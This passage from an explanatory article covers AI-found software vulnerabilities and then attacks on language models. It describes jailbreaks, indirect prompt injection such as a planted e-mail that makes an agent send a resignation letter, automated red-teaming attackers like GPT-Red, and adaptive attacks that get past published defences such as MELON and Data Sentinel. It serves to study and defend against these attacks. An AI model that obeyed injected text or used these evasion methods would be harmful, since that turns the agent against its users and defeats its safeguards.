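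A model that is very good at finding flaws is therefore risky to release. In April 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos Preview was too dangerous to offer to everyone, according to etn.se's *Enklare AI-verktyg hittar samma buggar som Mythos*. It gave about 50 organisations access so that they could search their own software for flaws before attackers did. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) dates the launch of this programme, Project Glasswing, to 7 April and lists Microsoft and Cisco among the partners. In August, Anthropic let more companies have their code scanned by the model's successor, Mythos 5. These companies receive the findings but can't use the model directly, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026).

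### Firefox and the partners' own software

The best-known early results come from Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. Mythos found 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, of which 180 were severe, 80 moderate and 11 minor, according to etn.se's *Mythos har hittat defekt i Curl*. In April, Mozilla fixed 423 vulnerabilities across all versions of Firefox, compared with its record of 31 for the previous year.

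OpenNET's *При помощи AI-модели Mythos выявлены 23 тысячи уязвимостей в открытом ПО* says that 271 flaws is ten times as many as an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, found in Firefox 148. A longer search may explain some of the difference. But Opus 4.6 had presumably already removed the flaws that were easiest to find.

By 22 May, Anthropic's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious, and judged the false alarm rate lower than that of human testers. Fixing so many takes a lot of people. ProPublica's *Anthropic’s New AI Model Can Identify More Software Bugs Than Ever* (2026) describes dozens of Microsoft engineers and managers meeting in mid-May as the company raced to repair what Mythos had found. In November, Microsoft released nearly 1,100 fixes, compared with about 100 a month in 2025, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security*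 (2026). Other AI tools found some of those flaws, and Microsoft doesn't say how many came from Mythos.

### From 37,966 findings to 217 fixes

Anthropic also searches open-source software itself and reports what it finds to the maintainers, the people who look after each project. Anthropic (2026) gives these totals for 2 November:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates produced by Claude | 37,966 |
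| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after a firm's review | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers without an outside check | 3,225 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Anthropic also keeps a public ledger, where it publishes a hash of each finding before revealing the details. Anyone can later use the hash to check that Anthropic hasn't changed its account. Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells data on vulnerabilities, went through the ledger's 7,349 entries. Infosecurity Magazine (2026) reports that 1,654 were duplicates and Anthropic had withdrawn 419, which leaves 5,276. Of these, 217 were marked as fixed.

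> 217 ÷ 37,966 ≈ 0.57% of all claimed findings
>
> 217 ÷ 5,276 ≈ 4.1% of the remaining ledger entries

The 0.57% is a poor measure of how well maintainers respond, because Anthropic had sent them only 5,087 reports. The 4.1% is fairer, but Infosecurity Magazine overstates Garrity's finding when it says all 5,276 had been validated. They are the entries that nobody has marked as duplicates or withdrawn. Anthropic sent most of the reports without an outside check and warns that those may contain false positives.

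Both percentages also use the ledger's 217 fixes, although Anthropic counts 629 patches, or 12% of the reports it has sent. Garrity had noticed a similar mismatch in September, when the ledger showed 202 fixes and the dashboard showed 421. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), he wonders whether Anthropic compiled the ledger with AI and didn't check it enough. At least part of the gap may be a delay, because Anthropic withholds a finding's details until its disclosure window closes. Garrity's *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* mentions a 45-day wait after a patch.

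This affects one of VulnCheck's main criticisms. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts just 15 new fixes since September. Anthropic's dashboard shows that patches rose from 97 on 22 May to 421 around the end of August and 629 in early November. That is roughly three a day in both periods, so fixing had neither stalled nor sped up, while Claude was adding more than 170 candidates a day.

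The 90 days that Anthropic gives maintainers can't explain all the unfixed flaws. In May, Anthropic said that most of its reports were still within that period, according to Root.cz's *Mythos odhalil 23 000 zranitelností v tisícovce projektů, tvrdí Anthropic*. Anthropic had sent 1,596 reports by then. Even if all 629 patches were for those 1,596 reports, maintainers would have patched only 39% of them after more than five months. The share of valid reports patched could be somewhat higher, because Anthropic later found that many of its reports were duplicates.

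All these figures leave out what partners fix in their own products. Mythos had found 271 flaws in Firefox by April, yet Anthropic's dashboard showed only 97 patches in late May, so it evidently didn't include most of Mozilla's repairs. Users also may not have installed the patches that the dashboard does include.

Garrity also points out that only two of the 442 catalogued vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic are known to have been used in attacks. This is weaker criticism than it sounds, because attackers use very few vulnerabilities of any origin. Hackaday reports that only around 200 of the about 95,000 vulnerabilities catalogued in 2026 are on the US government's list of exploited ones. If Glasswing works as intended, users will also get patches before attackers learn of the flaws.

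### The people who check the reports

Anthropic attributes the gap to a shortage of people. Claude can keep producing candidate flaws, but someone has to reproduce each one, judge how serious it is and write to the maintainer. In October, Anthropic said it was "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings".

The figures support this. Outside firms had reviewed 1,900 findings by 22 May and 6,376 by 2 November, an average of about 27 a day between those dates. At that rate, they would need more than three years to review the 31,590 remaining candidates, even if Claude found nothing new.

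The firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed. Garrity doubts this figure because the ledger contains many duplicates and withdrawn entries. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), a finding counts as confirmed if the bug is real, even if somebody had already reported it or the maintainers don't plan to fix it. The rate therefore shows that Claude is usually right about the code, but it doesn't measure how many of its findings are new or important. The firms also didn't review a random sample, because Anthropic gives priority to the findings that look most serious.

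Claude is much worse at judging severity. Garrity found that, among findings both Claude and the maintainers had assessed, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026) describes one case in which Mythos rated a flaw in a program called Temporal Server as critical. The maintainers gave it 2.3 out of 10, because an attacker would already need a privileged internal credential to exploit it. Claude could read the code, but it couldn't learn from the code who holds that credential, which is part of the threat model.

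On 8 October, Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, which searches open-source projects whose maintainers sign up. KIberblick's *OSS Scanner* (2026) notes that the tool sends its reports without human review, so the maintainers, who are often volunteers, have to check them. This removes the bottleneck at Anthropic by shifting the work to the maintainers. Even before the launch, some projects had asked Anthropic to hold back further reports until they had dealt with earlier ones.

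### What happened to curl

Daniel Stenberg leads the development of curl, a data-transfer tool and library with about 20 billion installations. In early May, he received a report from a Mythos scan of 178,000 lines of curl's code. It listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. @IT's *curl作者がクローズドの「Mythos」による17万8000行のコード分析結果を公開* (2026) reports that his team agreed with one, of low severity. Of the other four, three described limits that curl's documentation already mentions, and one was an ordinary bug. Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos was mostly marketing.

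He didn't mean that AI tools are useless. Over the previous eight to ten months, other tools had already led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in curl, so Mythos may have had less left to find. In October, Stenberg's *ignore the slop* (2026) rejected calls to ignore AI-assisted reports, because they are usually accurate and ignoring real vulnerabilities would leave curl's users exposed.

In November, OSS Scanner sent the project 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one go. VulnCheck cited an early count, in which the maintainers had rejected 19 of the first 34 as vulnerabilities. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, later gave his team's verdict on all 45:

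| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

Of the 45 reports, 41 (91%) pointed to a real problem, close to the 94.2% that Anthropic's outside firms confirmed. But only 11% of the reports described vulnerabilities by curl's recently tightened standards. These results are consistent with both Anthropic's claim of accuracy and VulnCheck's complaint about wasted effort.

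Someone has to read every report. The fix suggested in the one completely wrong report would have replaced correct code with code containing the vulnerability it was meant to remove. Some of the other suggested patches were nearly right, but most repairs needed human work, and eleven bugs were still open when Stenberg wrote. He said the project might reconsider taking part if the findings remained so trivial.

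### What it helps to know the rule

Maintainers mostly know what their program is supposed to do, while a model often has to infer it from the code. Anthropic measured how much this matters in December 2026, in the experiment with 21 known logic bugs. Nine of the bugs, the largest group, came from the database program SQLite.

According to Help Net Security, the researchers gave Mythos 5 a version of the code from before the bug was fixed. The model had three runs at each bug and could submit up to 1,000 inputs per run. A bug counted as found if at least one input produced different results in the old and repaired versions. In one set of trials the model saw only the code, and in the other the researchers also told it the rule that the code broke.

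| Method | Found from the code alone | Found when told the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Code review by an agent | 11 | 20 |
| Informal correctness proof | 8 | 21 |
| Fuzzing with a model's help | 0 | 1 |
| Symbolic execution guided by a model | 0 | 13, of which the tool confirmed 2 |

Symbolic execution runs a program on symbols instead of particular values and calculates which inputs would lead to each part of the code. Like fuzzing, it works best when failures are easy to recognise, and wrong answers usually aren't.

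Mythos found nearly every flaw when it had the rule. An informal proof depends on the rule even more than a review does, because the model must define "correct" before it can argue that the code is correct. If it picks the wrong rule, the proof may succeed and still miss the flaw, as the overdraft proof did for the bank transfer.

The experiment probably exaggerates how much a full specification would help. The researchers gave Mythos the exact rule that each bug broke, which also narrowed its search. A full specification of SQLite would contain a great many rules, and the model would have to check every one, even though the code already satisfies nearly all of them. That would take more computing time, though the model could check the rules separately.

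Newer models are also better at inferring rules. In code review without the rule, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one of the 21 bugs, Opus 4.5 found five and Mythos 5.2 found 15. Memory could explain some of this improvement, because the newest models recalled most of the bugs disclosed by the end of 2024. Mythos 5.2 found five of the nine bugs that were unfamiliar to every model and ten of the other 12. But Opus 4.5, which recalled none of the 21, also found a larger share of those 12 (four, compared with one of the nine), so the familiar bugs may have been easier to find.

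A product's owners can use this result more easily than attackers can, because they know which rules they intended and can write them down for their reviewers. An attacker with only the code has to guess the rules. This advantage is smaller for software that implements a public standard, because anyone can read the standard.

### Exploits in the laboratory and attacks outside it

In October 2026, Anthropic reported that an unreleased research model had found flaws in five widely used platforms and built working exploits for them. Root.cz lists the results:

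| Platform | What the exploit achieved |
|---|---|
| Chrome | Opening a web page started a program outside the browser's protected area, with no further click |
| Safari | One website got past the barrier that separates it from others |
| Android | The attacker obtained data from a locked phone |
| Windows | The attacker crashed the system remotely |
| Linux | The attacker gained full control of the machine |

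These were laboratory tests. Anthropic says it reported the flaws before publication and that fixes are available. The work led to 62 catalogued vulnerabilities in Chrome alone, all of high or critical severity. Nobody outside Anthropic is known to have repeated the tests.

In an earlier experiment, Anthropic tested whether models could turn known flaws into working exploits. It gave each model five attempts at each of 50 flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine. Mythos Preview succeeded in 181 of its 250 attempts, and Opus 4.6 in two. The test left out the browser's other protections, so these exploits wouldn't necessarily have worked against an ordinary user.

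In October, OpenAI ran a larger search of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Its unreleased model produced 948 working exploits that give an ordinary user account full control of the machine. The run cost about $1.2 million, or less than $1,300 per exploit. Hackaday compares this with the $20,000 that a well-known hacking contest has paid for a single exploit of this type.

Criminals and spies are using AI too, but the known cases are less dramatic. Galois' *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* says attackers used Claude and GPT models when they tried to break into the water system serving Monterrey, Mexico. In November, a group exploited an already public flaw in some installations of OpenSSH, a program for logging in to computers remotely, and installed a backdoor that appeared to be written with AI. There is no evidence in either case that the attackers used AI to discover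 a new vulnerability.

The total number of attacks also hadn't clearly risen by the middle of the year. Garrity reports in the podcast Open Source Security (2026) that the number of vulnerabilities attackers were using didn't grow in the first half of 2026, although far more were being published. This is mildly reassuring, but the figure predates the exploits from October, and investigators may discover some attacks only much later.

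### The case that defenders gain

Defenders may have the advantage in the long run because a given version of a program contains a limited number of flaws, and its owners can scan it before release, when attackers don't yet have access. If owners use the best models and repair what they find, attackers should eventually run out of flaws. Large companies have started doing this. Birchtree's *AI thinks different* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying the company has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

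Software keeps changing, though. Suppose each release adds a new flaws and the scan before release catches each flaw in the program with probability p. In the long run, the number r that remains after each scan satisfies

> r = (1 − p)(r + a), so r = a(1 − p)/p.

If each release adds ten flaws and each scan catches half of all those present, including any left from earlier releases, the number remaining after each scan settles at ten. If the scan catches 90%, it settles at about one. Better models therefore help the owner a great deal, but some flaws will remain as long as people keep adding faulty code.

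The formula also covers only flaws that the owner's scan has some chance of catching. A different researcher or a better model may find others, and this seems to have happened with curl. Mythos found one vulnerability there in May. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026*, reported that the project had 18 waiting for its next release by 12 June. In October it had another 22, one of them "rather significant", according to Stenberg (2026), in *All posts by Daniel Stenberg*. Some may have been in new code, but a nearly clean result from one model clearly did not mean that no flaws were left.

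Restricting Mythos gave defenders some time, but less than one might expect. According to etn.se, simpler AI tools find many of the same bugs. OpenSSH's developers say that, several times, people have independently found a flaw that an AI tool had already found. This overlap helps defenders because many of the flaws they fix are ones that attackers would have found. But it also makes delays in patching more dangerous, because someone else may already know about the flaw. OpenSSH's developers now plan to release fixes more often instead of saving them up.

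### The case that attackers gain

The opposite argument is that attackers need only one flaw and can act faster than defenders can patch. The flaw behind October's Linux exploit, for example, had been in Linux since version 4.4, which came out in 2016. The kernel's developers fixed it in mid-October, but on 31 October the makers of Ubuntu and Red Hat, two widely used versions of Linux, still listed their systems as vulnerable.

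During that gap, attackers can study the published fix to learn what was wrong. In an earlier test, Anthropic's model turned a known Linux flaw into a working exploit in less than a day for under $2,000. Security researcher Marcus Hutchins counted about 2.1 million servers that accepted the kind of connection involved in the October flaw, and he saw strangers apparently searching for vulnerable ones. As of 6 November, there was no sign of mass attacks.

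Attackers sometimes need more than one flaw. The Chrome exploit needed four because the browser has several layers of protection, and fixing any one of the four flaws would probably have broken that chain. Attackers could look for a replacement, but layers give defenders more than one chance to stop an attack. Defenders don't have those extra chances when a single server flaw gives a stranger full control at once.

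Whether attackers or defenders gain therefore depends heavily on who maintains the product and how quickly its users update. Microsoft can assign dozens of engineers to a single model's findings, while a volunteer project may have months of reports to read. Browsers mostly update themselves, but a server may run for years without an update. Finding a flaw in a chip's ROM before attackers do hardly helps the owners of finished chips.

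### Galois's case for proof

Galois, a formal verification company, thinks defenders will lose any race to find bugs. It argues that Mozilla's 423 fixes in one month should worry people because attackers can search with the same models, and nobody knows how many flaws are left. Galois wants developers to prove that critical parts of their systems are correct, such as the code that controls access or keeps programs out of each other's memory. AI would make this practical by writing the proofs. Galois says a completed proof would remove the need for further patches against whole classes of vulnerability.

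Galois is right that searching for flaws can't give the certainty of a proof, as the Mythos scan of curl showed. Its plan is already realistic for memory errors, since Claude's proofs about the 123 libraries ruled out such errors under stated assumptions.

But curl's record suggests that a proof of memory safety would leave many vulnerabilities in place. Stenberg, in *All posts by Daniel Stenberg*, counts 81 vulnerabilities that the project confirmed in 2026, up to mid-November. A memory-safe language would probably have prevented 14 of them, and a proof of memory safety would presumably have excluded roughly the same ones. To exclude the other 67, somebody would have had to write down the rules those vulnerabilities broke.

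Galois's last patch would also need to be updated often, because curl changes quickly. AI agents recently rewrote curl in Rust in a little over three weeks, reportedly for $8,600. In that time, curl's own developers made about 200 bug fixes that the Rust version lacks.

Writing down the rules could still help before anyone attempts a proof. In Anthropic's experiment, knowing the rule raised the number of bugs found by code review from 11 to 20, without any formal proof. A project like curl could first give its rules to a reviewing model and later use them as the specification for a proof of its most important parts.

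## AI attackers against the defences of language models

The flaws Mythos found in Firefox and curl were in source code, so a developer could repair each one by changing the faulty lines. Attackers can also target a language model itself. A model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers set during training, and people usually can't identify the few that cause a particular mistake. Developers therefore look for weaknesses by sending the model inputs and checking its responses. Increasingly, they use a second model to write those inputs.

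Makers of language models worry about two kinds of attack. In a jailbreak, a user gets a model to do something its maker has forbidden, such as explaining how to build a weapon. In a prompt injection, an attacker's text makes the model act against the people it works for. The attacker can type this text into the chat to try to override the developer's instructions (a direct injection), or put it in a web page, file or e-mail that the model reads for somebody else (an indirect injection). For example, Ana might ask her AI assistant to summarise her unread e-mail, and one message might contain an instruction to forward her tax documents to a stranger.

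### A model that attacks and a model that judges

Red teaming means attacking a system with its owner's consent to find its weaknesses. At first, people did this to language models by hand. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues published 38,961 such attacks in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022). They found that models trained on human feedback became harder to attack as they grew larger, while three other types did not.

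Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, automated the work with a loop that later projects still use:

1. An attacker model writes a question.
2. The target model answers it.
3. A judge, in this case a smaller model trained to recognise offensive text, scores the answer.
4. The attacker learns from the scores and writes new questions.

Perez and colleagues used a language model to attack a chatbot with 280 billion parameters. Before it was trained for the task, the attacker wrote 500,000 questions, and 18,444 (3.7%) drew an offensive reply. The researchers then trained it with reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error method that makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a high score. The most successful attacker drew offensive replies more than 40% of the time, but 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible", because the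 training had led it to repeat one topic that worked. A developer may learn more from an attacker that succeeds less often but exposes more varied failures.

If the judge doesn't recognise a harmful answer, this method won't report the failure to the developer or direct the attacker towards similar ones. Perez and colleagues presented their method as an addition to human testing, partly because people tended to write different kinds of questions from those the models generated.

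### OpenAI's attacker and the Atlas browser

An agent that can act is a more serious target than a chatbot. OpenAI's Atlas browser has an agent mode in which a model reads web pages, clicks and types on the user's behalf. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (22 December 2025) describes an attacker that the company trained with reinforcement learning to find indirect injections against this agent.

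Before submitting a final injection, the attacker could test a draft in a simulator, which showed how the Atlas agent would respond, including its private reasoning. The attacker could then revise the text and test it again, several times if necessary. OpenAI doesn't show the agent's private reasoning to outsiders, so its own attacker had an advantage over real ones.

Most earlier automated attackers caused simple failures, such as making a model print a certain phrase or take one wrong step. OpenAI's attacker could lead the agent through harmful tasks of tens or even hundreds of steps. It also found strategies that OpenAI had not seen in its human red teaming or in outside reports. In OpenAI's demonstration, the attacker plants an e-mail in the user's inbox. When the user later asks the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent comes across that e-mail and sends the user's chief executive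 a resignation letter instead.

OpenAI used these discoveries to further train the agent to ignore the attacks that still worked, and gave the new version to all Atlas users. It also used them to improve the safeguards around the model, such as monitoring. The company published no attack success rates from before and after the update, so readers can't tell how much safer Atlas became.

OpenAI said that prompt injection, like scams aimed at people, "is unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". According to Fortune (2025), its security chief, Dane Stuckey, hoped to stay ahead of attackers through automated red teaming and quick responses. Under this plan, OpenAI would repeatedly fix weaknesses, much as operating systems get monthly patches.

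### GPT-Red and the models trained against it

By July 2026, OpenAI had a much stronger attacker called GPT-Red. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (*GPT-Red*, 2026) trained it by self-play, in which the attacker and a varied group of defending models improve together. In each round, GPT-Red could change one tool's response or a few ordinary files that the defender would read. It earned a reward if the defender failed. The defender earned one for resisting the attack and finishing its original task, since a model that refuses every request is safe but useless. Automatic checks withheld GPT-Red's reward if it broke the rules, for instance by changing something a real attacker couldn't reach.

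An experiment with another model showed why rehearsal helps. Wallace and colleagues had an attacker either make independent attempts or see the result of each attempt before writing the next, with the same number of queries in both cases. It succeeded more often when it could learn from its failures, especially when it had many queries.

OpenAI trained its next model, GPT-5.6, on GPT-Red's attacks. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) gives these results:

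| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Scenarios in which GPT-Red broke GPT-5.1 | 84%, against 13% for human attackers |
| Injections that imitate the model's own reasoning | Success rates of up to 95% or more on GPT-5.1, below 10% on GPT-5.6 Sol |
| GPT-Red's direct injections against GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.05% succeeded |

The last figure covers attacks by the same attacker whose methods GPT-5.6 was trained on, so a different attacker might do better. It also covers only direct injections. On several tests of indirect injections, OpenAI reports that the model resists more than 97% of the time, which could still mean a failure rate many times higher than 0.05%. The company says that the model's ordinary abilities didn't suffer, but these are the company's tests of its own product. Wallace and colleagues themselves write that "robustness remains far from solved".

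The comparison with people needs some caution too. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the public competition that the scenarios came from. Participants could move freely among 13 models and 41 scenarios, so the human score depends partly on where they chose to spend their time.

### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

OpenAI was testing its own model, but in October 2025 researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several universities tested defences that other people had published. Most of those defences had reported attack success rates near zero. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), the researchers' paper, argues that such figures mean little because the developers had mostly used fixed lists of old attacks or general search programs with little computing power. An adaptive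 attacker knows or learns how a defence works and changes the attack to get past it. Cryptographers have long assumed that attackers know the design of a system.

The twelve defences rely on four ideas:

- **Prompting.** Spotlighting marks the text to help the model tell trusted parts from untrusted ones. Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. RPO adds a prompt optimised to prevent harmful answers.
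- **Training.** Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model on examples of attacks.
- **Filtering.** Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor use a separate detector to flag suspicious text.
- **Secret tests.** Data Sentinel and MELON perform a hidden check that an injection should disturb.

Nasr and colleagues attacked each with the methods they thought most likely to work. One was a search in which a language model rewrote the most promising attempts after seeing how the target had responded, for up to 800 queries. They tried this search on eight of the defences using AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an AI agent does office tasks while reading material that contains injections. For the seven that developers can add to an existing model, the table compares the search with AgentDojo's fixed attack:

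| Defence | Tasks completed with no attack (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | Fixed attack succeeds (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | Adaptive attack succeeds (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | Adaptive attack succeeds (GPT-5 Mini) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 47% |
| Sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 49% |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 75% |
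| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 56% |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 71% |

The fixed attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence, but the adaptive search succeeded in 75% of cases. A developer who ran only the fixed attack would therefore have wrongly concluded that the model was perfectly secure. Some defences helped GPT-5 Mini, and Spotlighting cut the adaptive search's success rate to 47% without reducing the number of tasks completed. PIGuard helped both models, but Gemini completed only about half as many tasks with it.

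The remaining five defences did no better. The MetaSecAlign paper reported that fixed attacks succeeded 2% of the time, but the adaptive search succeeded 96% of the time. An attacker trained by reinforcement learning had a success rate of 98% against RPO and 100% against Circuit Breakers, and it beat StruQ in every case tested. The Data Sentinel paper reported that the defence missed almost no injections, but the trained attacker evaded it every time and made the model perform a different task from the one it had been given.

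Knowing how a defence works can help an attacker defeat it, as with MELON. MELON runs the agent once on the user's request and again on a harmless request to summarise the same material. If the agent takes the same action both times, MELON raises an alarm, on the assumption that the material caused the action. The search found injections that took effect only in the first run. With Llama 3.3 as the model, it succeeded 76% of the time without details of MELON's design and 95% of the time with them.

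Automated attackers can also produce misleading results. In the StruQ experiment, the attacker raised its score by repeating a string many times, which did not test how well the defence worked. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked the successful attacks by hand.

They also held a competition with more than 500 human participants and $20,000 in prizes. People and the search both attempted 29 of the scenarios. At least one person succeeded in each, while the search succeeded in 69%, but this compares many people with a single run of one program. Three people tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

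Nine months later, GPT-Red outperformed people, 84% to 13%. The two studies used different models and scenarios, so comparing them doesn't show how much automated attackers improved. But OpenAI trained GPT-Red for this one skill in one of its largest training runs, whereas the 2025 search used an ordinary model as its attacker. That people did better in the earlier study is therefore weak evidence about attackers trained on GPT-Red's scale.

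### What 200 attempts do to a small rate

The competition that supplied GPT-Red's scenarios tested newer models on a much larger scale, and attacks succeeded less often. Its 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. An attack counted as a success only if the agent took the harmful action and, in nearly all scenarios, gave no sign of it in its final reply. Dziemian and colleagues report that all 13 models fell to at least one attack, with success rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

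A rate of 0.5% sounds reassuring until the attacker tries again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the probability of at least one success in n attempts is

> 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

For p = 1% and n = 200, this is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. The same formula gives:

| Success rate per attempt | Chance of success within 200 attempts | Attempts needed for an even chance |
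|---|---|---|
| 8.5% (Gemini 2.5 Pro in the competition) | More than 99.9% | 8 |
| 1% | 87% | 69 |
| 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.5 in the competition) | 63% | 139 |
| 0.05% (GPT-5.6 Sol against GPT-Red's direct injections) | 10% | 1,386 |

Real attempts aren't independent, so the formula can overestimate or underestimate an attacker's chance of success. Suppose a model has an average failure rate of 1% because it always fails in one scenario out of a hundred and never fails in the other 99. An attacker who picks a scenario at random and tries it 200 times still has only a 1% chance. An attacker who learns from each failure does better than the formula predicts, as the experiment with independent and sequential queries showed.

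In the competition, successes against each model rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, with no sign that participants were exhausting its weaknesses. But participants could switch scenarios, so the success rate might not hold for repeated attempts on one scenario. They could also see the whole conversation before attacking, which a real attacker usually can't. Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound for attacks like these, which insert one message into the conversation.

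A company can limit direct attacks by closing an account after several failures. Closing accounts does little against indirect attacks, because an attacker can send an e-mail to 200 people and wait for their assistants to read it. To keep the chance that any of 200 independent attempts succeeds below 1%, a developer would need a failure rate of about 0.005%, or one in 20,000. To be 95% confident that the rate was that low, a tester would have to make about 60,000 attempts with no successes, and the result would still be little evidence of how the system would handle a new type of attack.

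### Why nobody can simply prove a model safe

For an ordinary program, a proof avoids this problem by showing that the specification S holds for every input in T, the set an attacker can supply. For a language model, T is easy to describe because an attacker can write any text, but the first difficulty is describing S.

"The model does nothing harmful" has no formal specification. An agent that forwards Ana's tax documents helps her if the recipient is her accountant and harms her if the recipient is a thief. A proof checker can't tell these cases apart without a precise account of what Ana wants. Perez and colleagues used a classifier in place of such an account. Somebody could try to prove that a model never produces text that the classifier rejects, but an attacker would then look for harmful text that the classifier accepts. This is a harder form of the problem of faulty specifications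 that also affected the Signal proofs.

Another obstacle is that a language model receives instructions and data as one sequence of tokens. Database programmers had a similar problem when customers could type a command into the field for a name. They solved it by sending commands and data separately, so that the database never treats a name as a command. Developers of language models label the parts of the sequence that come from them, from the user and from outside sources, and train the model to give the first two priority. But nothing in the model's construction forces it to respect these labels. Some of the successful attacks on StruQ and MetaSecAlign imitated a developer's instructions, and GPT-Red learned to imitate the model's own reasoning.

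Researchers can prove something narrower, which they call certified robustness. Let f be a classifier, x an input and d(x, x′) a measure of how much x′ differs from x. A certificate for x with radius ε states:

> For all x′: if d(x, x′) ≤ ε, then f(x′) = f(x).

For a picture of a stop sign, d might be the largest change to any pixel. The certificate then guarantees that changing each pixel by at most ε cannot make the classifier label it as a different sign.

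Erase-and-check is a simple version for text. Suppose a filter detects a harmful request P, and an attacker tries to evade it by adding up to 20 tokens at the end. The defence runs the filter on the full text, then on the versions without the last token, the last two and so on, up to the last 20. One of these 21 versions is exactly P, so the filter flags it whatever the attacker added.

This proof is complete, but it doesn't cover an attacker who adds 21 tokens or rewords the request. If the attacker could insert 20 tokens anywhere in a text with a final length of 100 tokens, the defence would have to check more than 10²⁰ versions. The defence also raises false alarms when the beginning of an innocent question looks dangerous, as in "How do I kill a frozen program?" It is reasonable to assume small changes when an attacker puts stickers on a road sign, but not when they write a malicious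 e-mail, because they can choose all of its text.

Nasr and colleagues point to a similar limit in training. Training image classifiers against attacks that adapt during the training has made them robust, but only to the kinds of attack used. Claims that a defence is "provable" also need checking. The title of the paper that introduced MELON calls it a "provable defense", but adaptive attacks still got past it most of the time.

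### What the impossibility results assume

Researchers have also proved that certain defences can't work in general. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) study filters that block harmful prompts before they reach a language model. They show that for some models no such filter can work if it runs much faster than the model.

The argument uses a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to make but slow to solve. For example, starting with 2 and squaring it ten times, keeping only the remainder after division by 77 each time, gives 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16. Someone who knows that 77 = 7 × 11 can take a shortcut. The powers of 2 repeat every (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60 steps, so the exponent 2¹⁰ = 1,024 can be replaced by its remainder after division by 60, which is 4, and 2⁴ = 16. If 77 is replaced by a number hundreds of digits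 long, someone who doesn't know its two factors has no known way to avoid doing the squarings one after another.

An attacker can hide a harmful request in such a puzzle and disguise the puzzle as the ordinary, slightly random choice of words in an innocent prompt. A model that runs long enough solves the puzzle and follows the request. A much faster filter runs out of time and can't distinguish the prompt from an innocent one. The proof therefore depends on these assumptions:

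- Time-lock puzzles exist, which most cryptographers believe but nobody has proved.
- The filter runs much faster than the model and can't inspect its internal workings when it is in use.
- There are many different innocent prompts, so an unusual choice of words isn't suspicious.
- The model is one that Ball and colleagues have specially constructed to solve the puzzle and obey what it finds.

The last of these restricts the result most. Like Rice's theorem, the result rules out a method that works for every model, but it doesn't show that a filter must fail for a particular one. Nobody has shown that a commercial model solves hidden puzzles in this way. A company could also use a filter as powerful as the model, which the result doesn't cover. Ball and colleagues reply that a filter that powerful would need aligning too, and could then replace the untrusted model. They also point out that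 cryptographic weaknesses that once looked artificial have led to real thefts.

They prove related results for models that cooperate with an attacker by sharing a secret key, and for filters that check a model's answers. The result for answer filters holds even if the filter runs for longer than the model, but it assumes a standard of harmfulness that neither the filter nor the model can consult. That assumption is reasonable for a business plan whose damage will appear only years later, but not for a rule such as "never send a file to an address outside the company", which a program can check before the file leaves.

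### CaMeL and the limits of a deceived model

Rules of that kind lead to a different defence, which accepts that an attacker may deceive the model and limits the damage. Tech Digest reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre recommended this approach in December 2025 because prompt injection might never be fully preventable. OpenAI similarly advises Atlas users to keep the agent logged out of accounts it doesn't need and to give it specific tasks.

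CaMeL, a system from 2025, builds such limits into the agent. It develops an idea by Simon Willison, who proposed splitting the work between two models. Suppose Ana asks for a summary of her meeting notes to be sent to Ben. A privileged model sees only her request and writes a short program:

```
notes   = find_file("meeting notes")
summary = quarantined_model("Summarise this:", notes)
send_email("ben@example.com", summary)
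```

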